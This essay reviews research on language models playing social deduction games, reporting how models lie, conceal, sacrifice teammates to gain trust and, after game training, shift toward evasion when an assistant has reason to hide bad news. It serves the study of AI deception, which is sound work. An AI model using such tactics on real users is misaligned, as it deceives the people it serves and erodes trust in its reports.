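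**Private reasoning compared with public speech.** A werewolf that privately notes who believes it and then adapts its public speech to that belief is keeping its reasoning separate from what it says. WOLF records such notes but doesn't report how often they differ from the speech. In some cases, a model fails to keep the two separate. In one of Kao and colleagues' games, a mafia player called Finley had to choose a victim at night. In its private reasoning, Finley mistook this for the daytime vote and found Kennedy suspicious for copying other players' questions. A villager might reason this way, but Finley already knew who the mafia were. The confusion came from the prompt, which used the word "vote" for both occasions, and the researchers fixed the wording. Still, the model reproduced the usual talk of the game while losing track of its own role.

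Private notes are also imperfect evidence. A model writes them on request, and they may not describe what determined its choice.

In ordinary Werewolf, looking suspicious is bad for everyone, so a model can do well by voting against whoever looks most suspicious. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a Jester, who wins only by being voted out, to a version of WOLF without the seer. The Jester therefore tries to look guilty, and voting it out loses the game at once. A werewolf knows its partner, so it knows that any other suspicious player is either the Jester or an innocent.

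GPT-4.1's werewolves helped vote out the Jester on the first day in 60% to 70% of games, although the prompts warned all the other roles about this. GPT-4.1's villagers won 35% of their games with the Jester. When an ordinary villager took the Jester's place, they won all 11 games. The habit that works in the familiar game therefore seems to have carried over to one where it fails, as the second reading predicts. But the new task is also hard. Another model that read the finished transcripts identified the Jester only 25% of the time, which is chance among four roles.

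Some of the lessons the models wrote after playing the Jester fit the first reading better. DeepSeek V3.1 advised itself to vote against the consensus to look like a werewolf, but only after the main suspect was gone, to avoid looking like a villager. With such lessons, its Jester won seven of ten games instead of three. A gap that size would occur by chance about one time in six, so the benefit is uncertain.

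Mittal also argues that each model brings one style of lying to whatever role it plays, which would fit the second reading. The figures support this only in part. As the Jester, GPT-4.1 mainly distorted facts and DeepSeek mainly invented them, but as a werewolf GPT-4.1 mainly misrepresented its role or intentions. The models also classified their own lies, so they may differ only in how they label them.

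**Altered information about what others know.** The best test of this kind uses a game with no assigned liar. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four agents choose among four rooms in a Minecraft world. Three rooms hold food, and the fourth is a "death room". Only one agent knows which room that is. An agent alone in a food room scores 2, two agents sharing a food room score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. An agent in the death room loses a point. Nobody tells the informed agent to deceive, and it can get the top score honestly.

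Eight models from 2026 each played the informed agent 49 times. In 73% of the 392 runs, the informed agent deceived the others by the researchers' definition, which includes silence. When the researchers changed the game only by telling every player that one of them knew where the death room was, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. When they instead told the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal, only one model's behaviour changed.

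The announcement changed only what the others knew about the informed agent, not the agent's own knowledge or the scoring. This is strong evidence that most of these models considered what their listeners knew when deciding whether to deceive. The announcement may also have reminded the agent that the information mattered, but the sentence about the fatal room drew attention to the same information and had little effect, which makes this explanation less likely.

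The experiment shows that models deceive without an assigned role, although the scoring still rewards getting a room to oneself, which invites selfish play. In a further test with the open model Qwen3.6 27B, Casey and colleagues adjusted the network's internal activity in a direction linked to honest answers in other tasks, and deception fell to 0%. The model's conduct in the game seems to share something with honesty elsewhere, though the adjustment might simply make it volunteer more information.

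### Lying compared with detecting lies

The idea that models lie better than they detect lies goes back at least to *Hoodwinked* (2023), a text game with one hidden killer. More advanced models were better killers in 18 of 24 comparisons. Discussion still helped the innocent players on balance, who banished the killer in 55% of games with it and 33% without. The same idea is WOLF's guiding hypothesis, but it can't be tested with WOLF's labels.

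Other results don't show a general gap between lying and detecting lies. In Mini-Mafia, where a truthful witness is always present, the villager chose correctly in about 65% of games, though Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than chance in that role. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) reports that in 1,100 games of Among Us, another game with hidden killers, the killers mostly gave evasive answers instead of telling outright lies, and deception rarely helped them win. In the Kaggle tournament run by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, the two leading Gemini models did better than the other models both as werewolves and on the village side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost ground as the seer, who has to pass on private information without drawing suspicion. These ratings compare models within a role, so they can't show whether lying is easier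 than detection overall.

The newest models tested are those in Four Bridges. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 deceived in every run, while GPT-5.6 Terra deceived in 6%. The more capable models in a family were not more honest. The two Claude models usually proposed the death room to another agent, while Grok 4.6 mostly kept quiet or went along with a plan that sent someone there. The rates would be much lower if they counted only statements that the speaker knew to be false.

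The same models were poor at recognizing honesty. When the informed agent gave an honest warning, the others often challenged it, and agents who challenged it entered the death room twice as often as those who didn't. Doubting an honest warning is a different failure from believing a lie, and Casey and colleagues didn't measure how often listeners saw through a deceptive proposal. It is therefore unclear whether the newest models still lie better than they detect lies. Having them play every role in Mini-Mafia would test this, because the villager has to choose between a true story and a false one.

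## Social deduction beyond Werewolf

Mini-Mafia reduces social deduction to one villager who has to choose between two stories. Blood on the Clocktower, another social deduction party game, gives every player a private power and information that the others want. It tests whether the models' skill carries over to a harder game. Other experiments are needed to test whether that skill extends to games outside their training or to human opponents.

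### Blood on the Clocktower

The game keeps Werewolf's cycle of night kills and daytime votes to execute a player, but replaces the werewolves with a Demon, who does the killing, and its minions. The good side wins by executing the Demon, and the evil side wins if it kills off the good players first.

In Blood on the Clocktower, each player has a unique role and ability, and dead players keep talking and influencing the game, as Clocktower Radio's *How It Works* explains. Players on the good team can therefore compare many pieces of evidence, whereas in Werewolf often only the seer has any. But some of the evidence is false even when nobody lies. For example, one minion can poison a player, whose ability may then give wrong information, so contradictory reports don't prove that either speaker is evil.

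The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, ranked models by having them play 386 games. In each game, copies of one model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team. Each game therefore gives more information about the two models than a game with mixed teams would, but every agent cooperates only with copies of itself. The project cost about $20,000, or roughly $50 per ranked game.

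OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first, about 430 Elo points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. With the usual Elo formula, the gap gives Astra a predicted win rate of

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-430/400}}\approx\frac{1}{1+0.084}\approx 92\%$$

This is a prediction from all the games together, and it can differ from the score in the games that these two models played against each other. It also assumes that odds multiply along a chain of opponents. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language account of the benchmark, reports that Astra leads the March model GPT-5.4 by 580 points. Opus 4.6 is therefore 150 points ahead of GPT-5.4, with odds of about 2.4 to 1. Astra's odds against Opus 4.6 are about 12 to 1. Elo multiplies the two and predicts odds of about 28 to 1, or 97%, for Astra against GPT-5.4. That assumption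 may not hold in a game of deception, because a model can be good at fooling one particular rival.

The ratings are uncertain too. Clocktower Radio, a separate benchmark for the same game, reports margins of about 100 points either way after about 30 matches per model. If the ratings of Astra and Opus 4.6 were both that uncertain, Astra would still be clearly stronger, but the gap could be between about 290 and 570 points, and Astra's predicted win rate between 84% and 96%.

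Patel concludes that within a few months models became much better at staying coherent over long games, coordinating and reasoning strategically. The gain is real, but a single rating can't show which of these abilities improved. Blanco reports that OpenAI's advantage lies in the good role, where its models are more sceptical of isolated evidence, and that the two companies' models are almost equal at lying. On Clocktower Radio, where both models in a match play both sides, models with similar ratings can have different strengths. In May 2026 its two leading models, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, were rated 1747 and 1743. Kimi K2.6 won 76% of its games as good and 74% as evil, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro won 88% and 58%.

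### A demon who told the truth about a teammate

In one game Patel describes, Astra played the evil side against Claude Opus 5.5. The scheme involved three roles. The Investigator is a good player who learns who the evil players might be. The Undertaker, also good, learns the true role of an executed player. The Baron is a minion whose power doesn't require him to stay alive.

1. Harper, the Demon, claimed to be the Investigator.
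2. Alex, the Baron, privately suggested that Harper accuse him: "I'm expendable, especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper."
3. Harper accused Alex, and the good players executed him.
4. The real Undertaker learned that Alex had been the Baron and told everyone, concluding that Harper's information was real.
5. Harper became the most trusted player at the table, survived to the end and won the game for the evil side.

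The good players had confirmed the accusation but not the accuser. An honest Investigator might know that Alex was evil, and so would any of Alex's teammates. How much the discovery should have raised their trust in Harper depends on how often evil players sacrifice one another:

$$\frac{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{evil}\mid\text{correct})}=\frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{evil})}\times\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{honest})}{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{evil})}$$

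Suppose the villagers had thought Harper 60% likely to be honest, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If an honest Investigator's accusations are correct twice as often as an evil player's, a correct accusation raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. A correct accusation comes close to proof only if evil players almost never betray a teammate. Opus 5.5's villagers treated it as proof, which fits Blanco's account of how the two companies' models differ.

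Alex's message is good evidence of planning because Alex wrote before the execution that an Undertaker's report on it would strengthen Harper. Harper also acted on the message, so it is less open to doubt than an explanation that a model writes for the researcher. However, sacrificing a teammate to gain trust is a standard trick in Mafia, and the model had probably read about it. It still had to work out that an Undertaker might be in the game and that the Baron was the right player to sacrifice.

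Patel also writes that the games show the limits of current models in long-term strategy and reasoning. A second game gives an example, although Patel tells it to show the cleverness of the evil side. Opus 5.5 played evil against Opus 4.6, whose team included the Saint, a good player whose execution gives the evil side an immediate win. The villagers had correctly identified the Demon. One minion would become the new Demon if the old one died, so she joined the call to execute him. She added that if the game continued afterwards, the villagers should execute the supposed Saint next as a liar, which the Saint called a fair deal.

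It was a serious mistake. If the game continues after an execution, the dead player may have been innocent, or a minion may have taken over as Demon. Clocktower players normally know which characters might be in the game, so the Saint could have thought of the second explanation. Neither explanation shows that the Saint is lying, and a Saint has good reason to refuse any deal that ends in their own execution.

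Patel picked these games because they were impressive. The games show that the models can carry out such schemes, but not how often the schemes work. In other games an evil team may have given up a minion and lost because it was one player short. Blanco reports that the benchmark's website has published 538 games with every player's reasoning. A researcher could find every game in which an evil player accused a teammate and compare the evil side's win rate in those games with its win rate in the others. If teams that are already losing accuse teammates more often, the comparison would understate the tactic's value. Replaying the same game from just before the accusation, with and without it, would avoid this problem.

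### Training on three games and testing on three others

The models in Patel's benchmark were trained on text about social deduction games, probably including Clocktower itself. Training a model on some games and scoring it on others is a cleaner test of whether a skill transfers. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with Qwen3 models of three sizes, mainly the 4-billion-parameter one.

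The training and held-out games all come from *SocialGym* (2026), a collection of 22 social games in which code determines the winner. The training games were six-player Werewolf; Undercover, in which two players hold a slightly different secret word from the rest; and Insider, in which one player secretly knows the word that the others are trying to guess. The held-out games were Spyfall, in which a spy doesn't know the location that everyone else knows; Resistance, in which spies sabotage missions; and Chameleon, in which one player has to bluff without knowing the secret word.

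Training had two stages. In the first, the model imitated the moves of GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, but only from 292 games that these models had won. In the second, it learned by reinforcement from winning and losing:

1. Code draws 36 starting positions, 12 for each game, and plays each of them eight times.
2. The model being trained controls one player. Frozen copies from the first stage play its teammates, and Gemma 3 27B, a larger model, plays the other team.
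3. The game's rules determine who won, and the winner gets a reward $r$. An answer that the code can't read costs a penalty.
4. Code compares each of the eight results with the average for that starting position, $A=(r-\bar r)/\sigma$, where $\bar r$ is the mean reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation.
5. Training makes every move in a game with a positive $A$ more likely and every move in a game with a negative $A$ less likely.

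If the model wins two of the eight games from one position, each win counts +1.73 and each loss −0.58. If it wins all eight, every $A$ is zero, so it learns nothing from an easy position. Foolish remarks in winning games still get credit, as they did with the 2023 Werewolf agents, but training on about 52,000 games (180 rounds of 288) averages out much of this noise.

These are the 4B model's win rates against Gemma 3 27B. Each figure covers 360 games, half on each side, so two equally good teams would each score 50%.

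| Version of Qwen3 4B | Three trained games | Three held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| No training, with a playbook by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After 180 rounds of reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| After 240 rounds | 85.6% | 44.7% |

The best prompting method the researchers found was a playbook that GPT-5 wrote for each game after studying the untrained model's play. The playbooks added about six points on average, while full training added 48 points on the games used in training and 16 on the held-out games.

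Imitation raised the small model's score by 23 points on the trained games and by one point on the held-out games, so it taught the model how to play the trained games in particular. Reinforcement learning added 24 points on the trained games and 15 on the held-out games, so more than half of what it taught seems to carry over. Even so, the trained model was only roughly level with Gemma on the held-out games, at 54%. It clearly beat GPT-5-mini, which had no such training, only on the trained games. GPT-5-mini scored 64% on those and 56% on the held-out games.

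The 54% also overstates how well the method works on held-out games. He and colleagues reported the point in training at which the held-out score was highest, so those games were no longer a fair test. When they repeated the training, the held-out score reached 51% after 60 rounds and fell to 38% by round 180, while the score on the trained games again rose to 81%. Ten more runs with a lighter version of the training averaged 75% on the trained games and 46% on the held-out ones. On those averages, reinforcement learning added about 18 points on the trained games and six on the held-out ones, so only about a third of the gain carried over.

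Longer training made this worse. Between rounds 180 and 240, the model improved at the trained games and lost ten points on the other games. In Resistance, where spies win by sabotaging missions, its spies sabotaged 60% of missions instead of 98%. In Chameleon, it produced remarks such as "I need to eat some cheese". He and colleagues call this ordinary overfitting, as the model was specializing in three games and one opponent.

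### Finding liars carried over better than lying

The results split sharply by side when He and colleagues brought in an opponent that the model had never met, Qwen3.8 27B. These are the win rates over all six games, before and after the 180 rounds of reinforcement learning:

| Side | Against Gemma 3 27B | Against Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, which looks for the hidden players | 44% → 61% | 41% → 57% |
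| Hidden players, who deceive | 52% → 74% | 37.5% → 37.5% |

The majority's gain was almost the same against both opponents, but the liars' gain disappeared when the opponent was not Gemma. This suggests that the model had learned how to deceive Gemma rather than how to deceive in general.

On the majority side, the trained model cast 82% of its votes for a hidden player in the trained games, up from 63%, and 64% in the held-out games, up from 47%. It also called for votes against named players more often. In Werewolf, all the villagers voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, up from 15. A Seer who checks one of five other players on the first night has a 40% chance of finding one of the two werewolves, or about 24 times in 60 games, so the Seers' findings can't explain all 37. The villagers must also have picked up something in the discussion, although Gemma's werewolves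 may simply have given themselves away.

Part of the improvement came from a cruder tactic, copying. After 180 rounds, 43% of the model's speeches were near-copies of an earlier speech, up from 19%. Villagers repeated their teammates' words to coordinate their votes, and hidden players repeated their opponents' words to blend in. GPT-6 Luna, which rated the dialogue, gave the players lower scores for believability when copying was most common. Repeating a teammate almost word for word works well when the teammate is another copy of the same model, but human players would probably notice.

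The liars also accused players they knew to be innocent more often (34% against 22%) and made statements they knew to be false less often (8% against 13%). An accusation is harder to refute than a false statement of fact. The same shift appeared outside the games, in simulated conversations where an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. After 240 rounds, outright falsehoods had dropped from 47% to 31% of these conversations, while concealment and evasion had risen from 27% to 45%, so the model was about as truthful overall as before.

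All six games set a hidden minority against a majority that talks and usually votes, so the held-out games closely resemble the trained ones. Across 17 games of several kinds, the 4B model's Elo rating rose by 42 points, mostly because of the hidden-role games. Its results in bluffing games and in simple choice games from game theory did not change significantly.

### Games against people

The games of He and colleagues had no human players, and Patel's ranking also comes from models playing each other. The best-known result against people is older and comes from Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private and then all reveal their moves at once. Diplomacy has no hidden roles, but promises aren't binding, so players have to judge whom to trust.

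Meta's Cicero, described in Science in 2022, combined a language model with a separate planning module to play the board game Diplomacy. The planner used the board and the conversations to predict what the other players would do, and chose Cicero's moves. The language model then wrote messages to fit those moves, and filters removed messages that made no sense or gave away too much. In 40 games of an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

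Cicero shows that a program can negotiate successfully with people over long games. It is much weaker evidence about language models, because the planner made the strategic decisions. Wu and colleagues later used the same division in Werewolf, with one network to choose actions and another to talk. Cicero had also learned how people play Diplomacy by training on human games, whereas the agents of He and colleagues had learned to play against Gemma.

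Few studies since then have seated language models with people in social deduction games. In 2023 the Werewolf agent of Zelai Xu and colleagues did about as well as a human in the same seat, but a separate network made its final choices. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model directly on Werewolf games between several models and reported that it won 60% of its games against expert players. *Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025) put an agent that decides when to speak into online Mafia games, where it performed about as well as the human players. These results are encouraging, but the models are older than those in Patel's benchmark and each study covers only one game, so they can't show how well GPT-6 Astra would deceive an experienced Clocktower group.

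Games between models can't show how well a model would play against people, because a win rate changes with the opponent. In *SocialGym*, GPT-5-mini won 89% of its games as the werewolves against other models and 37% against copies of itself. Human villagers may catch lies that models believe, as Wu and colleagues found with their werewolves, but they may also miss contradictions that a model with a complete transcript would notice. A model could therefore do better or worse against people than against other models.

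Comparisons between models and people also depend on whether the game is played in text or speech. Models read every word of a discussion and reply in paragraphs, while people interrupt, forget, joke and judge a voice or a face. Playing only in text would remove some of the human players' best evidence, but using speech would test the model's voice along with its reasoning.

Patel's design would suit a fair test in which a team of experienced players faces a team of models, first as good and then as evil. Some games would also mix players and models on the same side. These would show whether a model can cooperate with partners who are not copies of itself, which neither Patel's ranking nor He and colleagues' training measures.
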